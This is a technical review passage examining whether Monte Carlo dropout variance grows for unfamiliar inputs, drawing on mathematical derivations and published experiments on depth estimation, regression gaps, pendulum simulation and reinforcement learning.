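### From outdoor to indoor images

In an earlier experiment, from 2017, Kendall and Gal reported numbers, while the soil moisture workshop paper has maps. They worked on two tasks that require a prediction for every pixel of an image. Depth estimation predicts how far away the object at each pixel is, and segmentation assigns each pixel to a class, such as road or building.

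The depth networks were trained on Make3D, a set of outdoor scenes measured with a laser scanner, which has 400 training images and 134 test images. The segmentation networks were trained on CamVid, which has 367 training images of streets by day and at dusk. The unfamiliar images for both tasks came from NYUv2, a collection of indoor scenes. The networks were DenseNets, in which layers also receive the outputs of earlier layers directly. They used a dropout rate of 0.2 after every convolutional layer (a layer that applies the same small filter across the whole image). Each image went through the network 50 times.

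Kendall and Gal also trained versions on half and on a quarter of the data. If dropout variance measures lack of knowledge, it should fall as the training set grows and rise on the indoor images. These are the averages over all test pixels for depth:

| Trained on | Tested on | Root-mean-square error | Noise variance | Dropout variance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quarter of Make3D | Make3D | 5.76 | 0.506 | 7.73 |
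| Half of Make3D | Make3D | 4.62 | 0.521 | 4.38 |
| All of Make3D | Make3D | 3.87 | 0.485 | 2.78 |
| Quarter of Make3D | NYUv2 (indoor) | not reported | 0.388 | 15.0 |
| All of Make3D | NYUv2 (indoor) | not reported | 0.461 | 4.87 |

The accuracy measure for segmentation is intersection over union, the area where the predicted and true regions of a class overlap divided by the total area they cover. The dropout variance is the variance of the network's scores before it converts them to probabilities.

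| Trained on | Tested on | Intersection over union (%) | Noise entropy | Dropout variance of scores (thousandths) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quarter of CamVid | CamVid | 57.2 | 0.106 | 1.96 |
| Half of CamVid | CamVid | 62.9 | 0.156 | 1.66 |
| All of CamVid | CamVid | 67.5 | 0.111 | 1.36 |
| Quarter of CamVid | NYUv2 (indoor) | not reported | 0.247 | 10.9 |
| All of CamVid | NYUv2 (indoor) | not reported | 0.264 | 11.8 |

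In all four comparisons, dropout variance was higher on unfamiliar images than on familiar ones. With the full training sets, variance on the unfamiliar indoor images was 1.75 times as high as on familiar images for depth and 8.7 times as high for segmentation. Kendall and Gal concluded that safety-critical systems need epistemic uncertainty to detect situations absent from their training data.

For depth, though, the standard deviation rises by only about a third, from 1.67 to 2.21. High variance is reasonable for a network trained on only 100 images, but the network trained on a quarter of Make3D had a higher variance on familiar outdoor images (7.73) than the fully trained network had on indoor ones (4.87). A threshold chosen for one network is therefore useless for another, even when they differ only in the amount of training data.

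Kendall and Gal write that more training data can remove epistemic uncertainty, but not for out-of-distribution inputs. The segmentation results fit this claim, since the variance on indoor scenes rose slightly, from 10.9 to 11.8, with four times as many street scenes. But in the depth results, quadrupling the number of outdoor images cut the variance on indoor images by 68%, about as much as on outdoor images (64%). In a Gaussian process with the usual kernel, by contrast, new observations far from an input hardly change the uncertainty there.

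A charitable explanation is that outdoor photographs may teach a network about perspective and texture that also applies indoors, in which case the outdoor and indoor images were not very different. Alternatively, more training may have made predictions agree across dropout masks on all images, including those about which the network had learned nothing useful. Errors on the indoor images would help distinguish these explanations, because under the first, the depth predictions should have improved as the variance fell. Kendall and Gal did not report those errors.

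In segmentation, aleatoric uncertainty more than doubled on unfamiliar inputs, from 0.111 to 0.264 with the full training set, although Kendall and Gal state that it does not increase for such inputs. For depth, it stayed about the same or fell. The dropout variance rose far more, so it may still be the better detector. On familiar test images, discarding the most uncertain pixels improved the accuracy of the rest by a similar amount whichever of the two uncertainties was used. Kendall and Gal suggested that each kind tends to compensate when the other is missing. As with soil moisture, the trained networks did not separate the two kinds of uncertainty as clearly as their definitions do.

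### Averages over whole datasets

An average over a dataset gives little information about single images. The depth average of 4.87 would result if every indoor pixel had 1.75 times the usual outdoor variance, but also if 90% of the indoor pixels had exactly the outdoor average of 2.78 and the other 10% had a variance of 23.7. In the second case, a threshold would miss most of the unfamiliar pixels. Kendall and Gal's table doesn't show which case is closer to the truth, and it can't be used to calculate an AUROC, which requires the variances of individual images or pixels.

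The comparison also has only two levels of familiarity. Indoor and outdoor photographs differ in lighting, cameras, objects and typical depth, and any of these might have raised the variance. Kendall and Gal did not run the reverse test, training on indoor images and testing on outdoor ones, so the comparison does not rule out that indoor scenes produce higher variance in any network. The soil moisture experiment included such a reversal. This explanation is more plausible for the depth ratio of 1.75 than for the segmentation ratio of 8.7.

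Within individual images, Kendall and Gal saw higher epistemic uncertainty on people in indoor scenes, and people were rare in the training set. This supports the claim better than the dataset averages do, because the camera and setting stay the same within an image. On Make3D, epistemic uncertainty was largest at distances beyond 70 metres, for which the dataset has no depth labels. The explanation is again ambiguous, because these pixels have no training data but also have the largest true depths. Since they were in a sense unfamiliar too, they may have raised the outdoor average and made the dataset comparison understate the growth in uncertainty.

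More recently, Sudhakar, Karaman and Sze (2026) studied depth estimation in *UfM\**. They want a small robot to detect at runtime when its depth network is failing, and they describe the ideal uncertainty as one that correlates with prediction error. They test on 100 video sequences from ScanNet, another indoor dataset, which they treat as out-of-distribution. They found that the accuracy of even a strong modern network, Depth Anything V2, can drop to zero on some ScanNet images. Their method compares the depths a network predicts for the same part of a scene as the camera moves, and it can be used alone or added to MC dropout.

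Sudhakar and colleagues warn that disagreement between views can miss consistent errors. Disagreement between dropout masks has the same limit.

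## What the mathematics of dropout variance allows

For a network with one hidden layer, a short formula gives the dropout variance exactly, without sampling. The structural objection to the belief that the variance grows for unfamiliar inputs starts from the fact that this formula contains no measure of distance from the training data.

### One hidden layer

Let h_j(x) be the output of hidden unit j for input x, and let v_j be the weight that connects this unit to the network's output. Dropout acts on the hidden units but not on the inputs. Most software divides the output of each surviving unit by 1 − p during the pass, which replaces the rescaling of weights after training. One pass then gives

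f(x) = b + Σ v_j h_j(x) d_j / (1 − p)

where b is a constant and d_j is the unit's entry in the mask, 0 with probability p and 1 otherwise. The variance of d_j is p(1 − p), and dividing d_j by 1 − p divides that variance by (1 − p)². The entries are independent, so the contributions of the units add up:

Var f(x) = (p / (1 − p)) Σ v_j² h_j(x)²

The training data affect this sum only through the trained weights, which are the v_j and the weights inside each h_j. If two training sets produce the same weights, the variance is the same at every input, even where one set has thousands of examples and the other has none.

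Two ReLU units can fit the training points x = −2 and x = 2, which both have the output 2. One unit gives x when x is positive, and the other gives −x when x is negative. With output weights of 1 and b = 0, the network computes f(x) = |x|. At p = 0.1, its dropout variance is x²/9.

| Input | Prediction | Dropout variance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| −2 and 2 (training points) | 2 | 0.44 |
| 0 (middle of the gap) | 0 | 0 |
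| 10 (beyond the data) | 10 | 11.1 |

The variance at 10 is what most users would expect. But at 0, in the middle of the gap, the network outputs exactly 0 under every mask, so the variance there is zero, which is lower than at the training points. A constant function of 2 fits the two training points just as well, and if that were the true function, the prediction at 0 would be wrong by 2.

The standard deviation in this network is always a third of the prediction, so it adds no information beyond the prediction. If the training points had been −10 and 10, both with the output 10, the same network would have fitted them. The variance would then be 11.1 at those points and 0.44 at x = 2, eight units from the nearest training point.

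Dropout training would tend to produce a different solution here, with b set to 2 and both output weights set to 0. This solution fits the two points with zero variance, and the variance at x = 10 is also zero. Verdoja and Kyrki saw this when they trained a larger network on noisy data with a constant average. The network's final constant became the average, and the dropout variance vanished everywhere.

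### Gaps between the data

The low variance in the gap reflects a general limit. Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019) proved in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* that the dropout variance of a fully connected ReLU network with one hidden layer is a convex function of the input, as long as dropout is not applied to the inputs. Between any two points, a convex function never rises above the straight line joining them, so the variance between two groups of data cannot exceed the larger of the variances at the two groups.

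The proof follows from the formula. A ReLU unit's output is zero on one side of a boundary and rises in a straight line on the other. Its square is flat and then curves upwards, so it is convex. A sum of convex functions with non-negative weights is also convex.

Suppose the training flats in the rent example measure 30 to 45 and 75 to 90 square metres, and the variance is 0.04 at 45 and 0.03 at 75. The variance at 60 square metres can then be at most 0.035, the average of the two. Longer training or a different weight decay may change the variances at 45 and 75, but they will still limit the variance between them in the same way.

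A convex variance can be correct, as it is for exact Bayesian inference in linear regression. Foong and colleagues therefore checked what exact inference would give for their networks, which had 50 hidden units and were trained on two clusters of points in a two-dimensional input space. They compared MC dropout with the Gaussian process that such networks approach as they become infinitely wide, and with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow sampling method that can approximate the true posterior closely. These two references gave almost the same result, with much higher uncertainty between the clusters than at them. MC dropout's uncertainty was no higher between the clusters than at them. The dropout approximation, rather than the network or its prior, therefore removes the uncertainty in the gap.

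It does so because dropout draws the mask entries independently. In an exact posterior, weights can be correlated, so an increase in one goes with a decrease in another. These changes can cancel at the training points without cancelling in the gap. Independent mask entries cannot produce this pattern.

The convexity proof covers any activation function whose square is convex. The square of tanh is not convex, but the formula limits its variance almost as tightly. The square of tanh increases with the absolute value of its argument, and on a line between two inputs that absolute value is greatest at one of the ends. Each unit therefore contributes no more in the gap than it does at the end where its contribution is larger, so the total variance cannot exceed the sum of the variances at the two ends. For the flats, the limit at 60 square metres would be 0.07.

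Neither limit applies to cosine units, which Gal and Ghahramani suggested for users who expect growing uncertainty. The function cos(πx/4) is 0 at x = −2 and x = 2 but 1 at x = 0, so a unit that computes it contributes the most variance in the middle of the gap. But the function is also 0 at x = 6 and x = 10, so a network would need many cosine units with different frequencies to avoid such zeros outside the data.

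### Beyond the data

Scaling an input by a growing factor t moves it away from the origin in a fixed direction. Once t is large enough, each ReLU unit either stays constant, usually at zero, or grows in proportion to t. The variance therefore grows at most in proportion to t², whether or not there are training data along that direction.

The same bound holds for deeper ReLU networks. Under any one mask, such a network consists of finitely many linear pieces, and the input stays within one of them once t is large enough. Each masked output is then linear in t, so the variance across masks grows at most with the square of t.

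ReLU units do not guarantee that variance grows away from the training data, however. A single unit can fit training data on the line y = x between 0 and 2. At x = −10 that unit outputs 0, so the prediction and its variance are both 0. If y = x still holds there, the error is 10. A wide network usually starts with some active units in each direction. But if no training example activates a unit, only weight decay acts on its weights, shrinking them towards zero.

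With tanh units, no h_j² can exceed 1, so the variance is bounded:

Var f(x) ≤ (p / (1 − p)) Σ v_j²

For 100 tanh units with output weights of 0.1 and a dropout rate of 0.1, the variance cannot exceed 0.11 at any distance from the training data. This fits the bounded uncertainty that Gal and Ghahramani saw in their tanh networks. A squared-exponential Gaussian process always reaches its maximum variance far from the data, but a tanh network may already be close to its limit at the training inputs. If the units' squared outputs average 0.8 there and the output weights are equal, the variance can rise by no more than 25% for any other input.

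### What deeper networks can represent and what they learn

A second hidden layer removes the limit on gaps in principle. Foong and colleagues proved that a ReLU network with two hidden layers and enough units can approximate both any continuous prediction function and any continuous non-negative variance function at once. The approximation can be arbitrarily close within a bounded region of inputs, and the result holds for every dropout rate between 0 and 1.

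The formula for one layer helps explain why. Two units with the same activation and output weights of v and −v cancel in the average prediction, but both add to the variance. In a second hidden layer, their shared activation can be nearly any function of the input, including one that peaks in a gap in the training data. The network can also reduce unwanted variance by replacing one unit of weight v with n identical units of weight v/n, which keeps the average prediction the same and divides the variance from that unit by n.

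This result also requires that dropout not be applied to the inputs. Foong and colleagues show that with dropout on the inputs, even an arbitrarily deep network can be unable to have low variance at two inputs with very different average predictions. Gal's single-input plots had the same problem. A pass that drops the input gives the same output for every query, so the passes cannot all stay close to different predictions at two queries.

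Even when a network can represent high variance in a gap between clusters of data, training may not produce it. Foong and colleagues trained networks of increasing depth on the two clusters and compared their standard deviations with those of the matching Gaussian processes at 300 points along a line through both clusters. Dropout's standard deviation was often about ten times too small between the clusters and somewhat too large at them, and adding layers did not help. In a five-dimensional input space, networks with three hidden layers also had either too little uncertainty between clusters or as much uncertainty at the data as between clusters.

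The training objective seems to be part of the cause. In another test, Foong and colleagues set a network's parameters so that its uncertainty was high in the gap, as it should be. Training the network in the usual way then removed that uncertainty.

They also tried a practical task, active learning, in which the model's uncertainty determines which examples to label next. The data were 11,934 measurements from a naval propulsion plant, with 14 inputs each. Each model began with 5 random examples and then received 50 more, one at a time, each time the one with the highest variance. For comparison, they also added examples at random. The table gives the typical (root-mean-square) prediction error afterwards, on a scale where always predicting 0 gives an error of about 1.

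| Hidden layers | Gaussian process, highest variance | Gaussian process, random | MC dropout, highest variance | MC dropout, random |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.69 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.38 | 0.43 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.45 | 0.47 |

Choosing by variance cut the Gaussian process's error by about a factor of three. With one hidden layer, choosing by dropout variance tripled the error compared with random choice. Deeper networks did not show that harm, but their uncertainty estimates gave little or no benefit.

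Foong and colleagues picked this dataset because they had already seen active learning fail on it, so the table does not show how common such failures are. Most of the variation in the data also lies along a single direction, which puts many points between others. In a typical dataset with many inputs, few new points may lie between training points in this sense, and the convexity limit may matter less. Active learning also failed because the variance stayed high in clusters where the network already had many examples, so the procedure kept choosing more points from them.

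### More data at the same inputs

Ian Osband had raised a similar objection in a 2016 workshop paper, *Risk versus Uncertainty in Deep Learning*. Epistemic uncertainty should shrink as data accumulate, but dropout variance need not shrink if the dropout rate is fixed. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018) state one version of this as a lemma in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. For any network and any measure of error, copying the whole training set any number of times leaves the distribution of dropout outputs unchanged, because training minimises an average over the examples and the copies do not change that average.

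One weight is enough to illustrate this. Let a pass output w with probability 1 − p and 0 with probability p, and let every training example have the output y. The average squared error is

(1 − p)(w − y)² + p y²

Only the first term depends on w, so training sets w = y. The dropout variance is then p(1 − p)y², however many copies of the example the training set contains. With y = 5 and p = 0.2, four passes in five give 5 and the rest give 0, for a variance of 4.

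The variational derivation of dropout requires weight decay to weaken as the number of examples N grows, as Foong and colleagues note. In this example, weaker weight decay makes the problem worse. If the noise variance and the length-scale are both 1, the fitted weight is 5N/(N + 1), which rises towards 5 as N grows, and the variance rises with it.

| Copies of the example | Exact posterior variance | Dropout variance without weight decay | Dropout variance with the weight decay from the derivation |
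| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.5 | 4 | 1 |
| 9 | 0.1 | 4 | 3.24 |
| 99 | 0.01 | 4 | 3.92 |

Using more units makes the variance smaller but does not make it respond to the amount of data. Verdoja and Kyrki, who corrected an error in Osband's calculation of the weights, give the variance for K such units whose outputs add up to the prediction. Where ȳ is the average output in the data, it is

K p(1 − p) ȳ² / (K(1 − p) + p)²

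The formula for dropout variance includes neither the number of training examples nor the noise in them. Verdoja and Kyrki checked this with 500 units, a dropout rate of 0.2 and 3,200 training values that averaged 10. The formula predicts a variance of 0.050. They measured 0.058 when the noise had a standard deviation of 1 and 0.076 when it was 10, and they attribute the differences to sampling noise. The usual variance of an estimated average is the noise variance divided by the number of examples, which would be about 0.0003 in the first case and 0.03 in the second. Dropout variance was too large in both cases and changed little when the noise variance increased a hundredfold.

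Variance that doesn't shrink with more data matters for unfamiliar inputs because a user detects them by comparing their variance with that of familiar inputs. If the variance at a familiar input stays at 4 after a million examples, the variance at an unfamiliar input has to exceed 4 to stand out. Osband and colleagues also show that this persistent variance can harm decisions. Suppose an agent chooses between two slot machines by comparing random dropout predictions of their payouts. On any round, dropout may remove all the units that support the better machine, so the agent never stops making some bad choices.

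But the lemma concerns exact copies, and new examples at other inputs can change the weights. In Kendall and Gal's depth networks, dropout variance on outdoor images fell as the training set grew, although the dropout rate stayed the same. In Osband and colleagues' small example, however, a network with two hidden layers of 20 units, the spread did not narrow with more data. Gal, Hron and Kendall (2017), in *Concrete Dropout*, addressed the problem of the fixed rate by letting training adjust it.

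### The dispute over whether dropout is Bayesian

These results are relevant to the argument that dropout variance should grow because dropout approximates a Bayesian posterior. Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues (2021), in *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?*, conclude that the method is "essentially non-Bayesian". Their test model is a weighted sum of ten bell-shaped curves spaced evenly along the input range. They drew the true weights at random, generated noisy observations and fitted the model in several ways.

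Ten weights have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible masks, so MC dropout can produce only 1,024 functions. None of them was the true function, so the dropout posterior assigned it zero probability. The dropout posterior's divergence from the exact posterior was infinite, compared with 0.8 to 4.2 for the Gaussian approximations. All 1,024 functions also use the same fitted weights, with some set to zero. Le Folgoc and colleagues call the arrangement of these functions an artefact of the method, unrelated to what the data leave uncertain.

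The bell-curve model also shows how this can affect a gap in the training data. Suppose the curves barely overlap and no observation lies near one of them. That curve's weight had a variance of 1 before the data arrived, and the exact posterior leaves it at 1, so the uncertainty should be greatest at the curve's centre. In dropout training, however, weight decay moves the fitted weight to 0. Dropping a weight that is already 0 changes nothing, so the dropout variance at the centre is zero.

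The zero probability is a weaker objection than it sounds. A deep ensemble of five networks can produce only five functions and would almost certainly miss the true one too. The spread of the predictions matters most to a user, and a finite set of functions can spread widely where there are no data. Gal and Ghahramani's full derivation also avoids an exact zero by using very narrow Gaussians. However, Hron, Matthews and Ghahramani (2018) found in *Variational Bayesian Dropout* that the mismatch between dropout's distribution and the true posterior leaves the variational objective ill-defined.

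Le Folgoc and colleagues offer another interpretation, which keeps part of the Bayesian account. They treat the masks as part of the model, with a prior belief that each weight is absent with probability p. Training then finds a single best value for each weight. A full Bayesian treatment would also use the data to update the probabilities of the masks, making those that fit the data badly less likely, but MC dropout draws masks from the unchanged prior. On this reading, dropout variance measures how much a prediction varies with the random choice of units. That variation may well be greater for unfamiliar inputs, but Bayesian theory does not guarantee it.

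### Classifiers far from the data

A classifier converts its scores into probabilities with the softmax function, so a user who monitors the probabilities may see the variance shrink with distance even as the variance of the difference between scores grows. With two classes, the probability of the first is 1/(1 + e^(−s)), where s is the first class's score minus the second's. Suppose there are two equally likely dropout masks, and s is x under one and 3x under the other. At x = 1, the probabilities are 0.73 and 0.95, with a variance of 0.012. At x = 10, both are almost exactly 1, and their variance is about 0.0000000005. Over the same distance, the variance of s grows from 1 to 100.

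Ulmer and Cinà (2021), in *Know Your Limits*, proved a general version for ReLU classifiers. They increase one coordinate of the input without bound while holding the others fixed. Eventually the input stays within one linear piece of the network, where every class score changes at a constant rate. If none of these rates is zero, the softmax saturates, and further movement has almost no effect on the probabilities. If the rates also all differ, one class's probability tends to 1.

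When these conditions hold for every mask, each pass ends up fully confident in some class. If a share q of the masks picks a given class, that class's probability is 1 in a share q of the passes and 0 in the others. Its average is q and its variance is

q − q² = q(1 − q)

If all masks give the same prediction, the variance is zero. If nine in ten do, it is 0.09, and an even split gives the maximum of 0.25. Mutual information also settles at a fixed value, which is 0.47 bits for two classes and a nine-to-one split. Ulmer and Cinà's theorem covers variance, mutual information, the entropy of the average prediction and the highest class probability. It also applies to deep ensembles.

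The fixed limit depends on which class the network predicts under each dropout mask, which may have little to do with how unlike the training data the input is. If the predictions split evenly, the limit is the highest variance possible, so having a limit is not a fault in itself. But if every mask gives the same class far from the data, the variance there can be lower than for an ordinary training example near the border between two classes.

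Ulmer and Cinà illustrated the theorem with two interlocking crescents of points, one per class. For most methods, including MC dropout, uncertainty was constant across large, open-ended regions away from the data. It kept changing near the borders between classes, where a small movement can still change the prediction. Mutual information from MC dropout was lowest around the training data, as it should be, so the method can succeed locally even though its uncertainty levels off farther out. The theorem concerns inputs that can grow without limit. A faulty laboratory value in a patient's record can be thousands of times too large, but a pixel cannot be brighter than the camera's maximum, so a photograph may never get far enough from the training data for the softmax to saturate.

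## Controlled experiments in which the variance did not grow

The networks that Foong and colleagues trained had too little dropout variance between clusters of data. Other researchers have run tests on simulated data, where they choose which region to leave out and know the true answer there.

### A curve with a gap

Djupskås and colleagues generated data from a function of one input, the sum of sin(4x) and a random quadratic. The inputs ran from −1.3 to 1.3, with no training data between −0.5 and 0.5. They used 15, 50 or 150 training points and added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 or 0.2.

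Their dropout network had two hidden layers of 32 ReLU units and a dropout rate of 0.15. They applied dropout only to the hidden layers, which avoids the spurious variance that input dropout causes. The two reference models were a Gaussian process with the squared-exponential kernel and a Bayesian neural network whose weights they sampled from the posterior with a method related to Hamiltonian Monte Carlo.

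More data improved the predictions of all three models, even inside the gap. The Gaussian process and the Bayesian network had narrow 95% intervals near the data and wide ones in the gap and beyond the data. The dropout intervals had about the same width everywhere, and in places they were narrower away from the data than near it.

With the larger noise in the training data, dropout variance rose near the data, as did the Gaussian process's variance. But dropout variance rose by a similar amount in the gap, so it still did not change with distance from the data.

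Djupskås and colleagues saw no pronounced increase in variance in the gap or beyond the data, and the result beyond the data is the stronger evidence. The variance of a ReLU network tends to grow with the size of its input. The gap lies around zero, where the inputs are smallest, so this tendency could have hidden a modest rise there. Beyond the data, the same tendency should have helped the variance to grow.

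Repeating the experiment from four random sets of starting weights gave different average predictions but the same flat variance. Over 100 sets, the mean squared error averaged 0.384, with a standard deviation of 0.156, so a network's error depended a good deal on its starting weights.

### A field with an unseen disc

The second experiment had two inputs. Djupskås and colleagues built a smooth surface with rapid ripples in the middle and a ring of small bumps. They took training data only from outside a disc that contained the ripples. No model could have inferred the ripples from those data, so a good uncertainty estimate had to be high there.

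The Gaussian process's variance was low where there were data and higher in the disc. The dropout variance was constant across the surface, even though the network's errors in the disc were large. The experiment counts against the popular belief that dropout variance increases with distance from the training data and with the network's error.

The Gaussian process had 500 training points and the dropout network had 10,000, which Djupskås and colleagues chose so that both models fitted the training data about equally well. The larger training set might have lowered the dropout variance in the disc as well as outside it, much as more outdoor images lowered Kendall and Gal's depth variance on indoor scenes. But the curve experiment used equal training sets and gave the same flat result, so the difference in training set size is unlikely to be the main cause.

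The choice of network is a more serious limit. Both experiments used one dropout rate and small layers, with 32 units for the curves and 124 for the surface. Gal and Ghahramani used similar rates for the carbon dioxide record, but their layers had 1,024 units, and the uncertainty of their ReLU network did grow. Djupskås and colleagues also kept the weight decay fixed at 0.0001, although the derivation of MC dropout requires it to fall tenfold as the number of training points rises from 15 to 150. Most of these networks were arguably not the approximation that the theory describes, but many users train networks of this kind.

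Djupskås and colleagues judged the shape of the variance from plots and did not report its correlation with distance or error. They write that further experiments are needed before anyone can fully reject the method. In their preprint's abstract, they state that the dropout estimates are not as reliable as those of traditional Bayesian methods, but in the version published in January 2026 they write that the estimates "may not be as reliable".

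### A pendulum outside its training range

Caldeira and Nord (2020), in *Deeply Uncertain*, ran a test with more inputs and far more data. The task was to calculate the gravitational acceleration g from measurements of a simulated pendulum. For small swings, the formula is

g = 4π² L / T²

where L is the length of the pendulum and T is the time it takes to swing back and forth. Each example had 13 inputs: the length, the mass, the largest angle and ten noisy measurements of T. The training set had 90,000 examples, with g between 5 and 15 metres per second squared and L between 0.2 and 0.8 metres.

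Caldeira and Nord compared a deep ensemble, an approximate Bayesian neural network and concrete dropout, the version of MC dropout with learned dropout rates. All the networks had three hidden layers of 100 ReLU units. Each uncertainty estimate came from ten predictions and combined their spread with a learned noise term.

In one test, they increased L and T together, which made the inputs unlike the training data but kept the correct answer, g, within its training range. They measured miscalibration across intervals of all widths, on a scale where 0 is perfect and 0.5 would mean that no interval contained the true value. The table gives averages over six runs, with the uncertainty of each average after the ± sign.

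| Method | In range (0.2–0.8 m) | Slightly out (0.8–1.2 m) | Far out (1.2–1.6 m) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Concrete dropout | 0.019 ± 0.004 | 0.07 ± 0.03 | 0.21 ± 0.06 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.026 ± 0.003 | 0.017 ± 0.002 | 0.035 ± 0.008 |
| Bayesian network | 0.035 ± 0.003 | 0.026 ± 0.006 | 0.067 ± 0.019 |

Of the three methods, dropout scored best on inputs within the training range and worst on inputs outside it. Slightly outside the range, its average score is too uncertain to distinguish it clearly from the Bayesian network, but far outside, the gap is much larger than the variation between runs would suggest. Prediction accuracy does not explain the difference, since all three methods had nearly equal errors on familiar data.

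The variance did not grow because the learned dropout rates had fallen below 0.0001 in every layer. With 300 hidden units and a rate of 0.0001, a pass has about a 3% chance of dropping any unit. All ten passes therefore use the complete network for about 74% of inputs, and the dropout variance for those inputs is exactly zero. Caldeira and Nord found zero variance for a large majority of inputs, whether or not they resembled the training data. The good score on inputs within the training range must have come almost entirely from the learned noise term.

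Caldeira and Nord point out that low epistemic uncertainty is reasonable inside the training range, given so much data and such a simple task. But the dropout rates learned there apply to all inputs, and they leave almost no dropout with which to detect unfamiliar ones. The experiment is strong evidence of this failure, but it is weak evidence about dropout at ordinary rates because Caldeira and Nord did not test a network with a fixed rate of 0.1, which would drop about 30 of the 300 hidden units on each pass.

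Far from the training lengths, all three methods underestimated their errors, although the ensemble did so only mildly. A further test used values of g above 15. The spread of the ensemble and of the Bayesian network rose slowly, which might have been enough to flag the inputs as unfamiliar, but it was much smaller than the errors. Every model kept predicting values near the top of the training range and never above it, so for a true value of 20 the prediction was wrong by at least 5. Ten networks that all predict about 15 have a small spread, however large their error is.

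### Variance that grew but stayed tiny

A later experiment on fluid dynamics suggests that a very low dropout rate can preserve the shape of the variance but badly distort its size. In *Quantifying Out-of-Training Uncertainty of Neural-Network based Turbulence Closures*, Grogan, Dhulipala and colleagues (2025) trained networks to reproduce a known turbulence-modelling formula. The formula has two inputs and changes form across a boundary in the space of their values. They trained on inputs from one side of the boundary and tested on both sides, then repeated the experiment with training inputs from the other side.

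The dropout network had two hidden layers of 20 ReLU units and a fixed dropout rate of 0.1%, so about 96% of passes drop no hidden unit. Even so, its uncertainty rose in the region without training data in both versions of the test. Its miscalibration scores were 0.485 and 0.439, close to the worst possible value of 0.5, compared with 0.138 and 0.116 for a deep ensemble.

So dropout variance can grow with distance from the training data and still give almost useless intervals. A user who only ranked inputs by variance might not notice this problem, but the ranking would also have misplaced some of the errors. In one version of the test, the largest errors were not at the points farthest from the training data. The uncertainty of dropout and of the Gaussian process, the usual standard for growth with distance, followed distance alone. The ensemble's uncertainty came closer to the pattern of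 the errors.

### An agent in a mirrored room

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial which actions earn the most reward. Sedlmeier, Gabor and colleagues (2019), in *Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on a grid 12 squares wide and 4 high, with a wall down the middle. The agent started somewhere in the left half and had to reach a goal in the right half. It lost 1 point for each step and earned 100 for reaching the goal. The agent's network estimated the total reward that would follow from each possible move, and the researchers measured its uncertainty about the chosen move.

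To create unfamiliar inputs, Sedlmeier and colleagues swapped the two halves of the room, so that the agent started on the right and the goal was on the left. The network had a separate input for each square, indicating whether the goal was there. During training, the inputs for a goal on the left were always zero, so they gave the network no information for adjusting the weights attached to them. The mirrored room switched on one of these inputs, about which the network had almost certainly learned nothing.

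One dropout network used ordinary dropout at a rate of 0.05, and the other used concrete dropout. Both had two hidden layers of 64 units, and uncertainty was estimated from ten passes through each. They were compared with a bootstrap network that had hidden layers of the same size but ten separate output layers, called heads. Each head learned from a random fifth of the agent's experience, and the disagreement among heads served as the measure of uncertainty. A second version of the bootstrap network added the output of a fixed random network to the heads, to make them differ more where there were no data.

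Over 10,000 training episodes, the uncertainty of both bootstrap versions fell in the familiar room and was always higher in the mirrored one. Neither dropout method showed this pattern consistently. Early in training, their uncertainty was often higher in the mirrored room, but later it was lower there. Their uncertainty in the familiar room sometimes increased with training.

The size of the outputs might explain the reversal. An agent that has learned the task should assign values approaching 100 to familiar situations near the goal. In Verdoja and Kyrki's formula, dropout variance grows with the square of the average output, so learning these high values could raise the variance for familiar situations. Sedlmeier and colleagues did not test this explanation. They left open whether their result reflected a general weakness of dropout in sequential decisions or was specific to this environment.

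In a follow-up, *Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Classification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Sedlmeier, Gabor and colleagues (2020) added a second environment and several degrees of unfamiliarity. They moved the start and goal of the grid step by step towards the opposite sides. They also trained an agent to land a simulated spacecraft on a pad in the upper left of the scene, then moved the pad towards the lower right. The only dropout method they tested was concrete dropout, now with 40 or 80 passes.

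The method flagged an input as unfamiliar if its uncertainty was more than one standard deviation above the training average. The F1 score measured how well this worked. It combines the share of flagged inputs that were unfamiliar with the share of unfamiliar inputs that were flagged, and a perfect score is 1.

| Environment | Concrete dropout | Bootstrap methods |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grid | 0.020 to 0.738 | 0.674 to 0.958 |
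| Spacecraft | 0.280 to 0.484 | up to 0.903 |

The bootstrap scores generally improved as the environment moved farther from the training conditions, but the dropout scores had no apparent relation to the size of the change. A badly chosen threshold cannot fully explain this, because average dropout uncertainty in the most altered version of the grid did not separate from the training average as learning went on. Dropout uncertainty also did not track the agent's performance. It dropped sharply between the second and third alterations of the grid, even though the agent's reward also fell.

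The main limitation of the follow-up is that it used only learned dropout rates, and the paper does not report them. If they fell close to zero, as they did for the pendulum, the results provide little evidence about ordinary dropout. The 2019 experiment did include a fixed rate, but it was low, at 0.05.

### Masks of one network and separate networks

The usual explanation for these failures is that the masks of one trained network give predictions that are too similar. Training can end at many different sets of weights that fit the data about equally well, so in a gap in the training data, one network's curve may bulge upwards while another's dips. Every mask of the first network modifies the same fitted weights, so most of its masked curves will also bulge upwards, and their spread will not reflect the possibility of a dip.

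Much of the evidence for this diagnosis comes from Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*. They trained image classifiers several times from different random starts, and also sampled variants around single trained networks with dropout and other methods. They then counted how often two classifiers labeled the same image differently. Variants of one network made predictions close to the original's, even when their weights had moved far from it. Separately trained networks disagreed more at the same accuracy, and this advantage was greater for harder tasks and more powerful networks.

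Gillis and Trappenberg adopt this explanation in their July 2026 survey. They conclude that MC dropout tends to underestimate epistemic uncertainty, particularly far from the training data, because it explores only the neighbourhood of one solution.

Low disagreement between dropout masks does not by itself imply flat variance, though. Suppose the variance across masks is 0.001 on familiar inputs and 0.01 on unfamiliar ones, while the variance across separate networks is 0.01 and 0.1. The variance across masks is ten times smaller, but both variances rise tenfold, so both methods could be equally good at detecting unfamiliar inputs. Grogan and colleagues' network had small but rising uncertainty like this. The diagnosis explains a flat curve only if the part of the disagreement that grows away from the data is missing within a single network.

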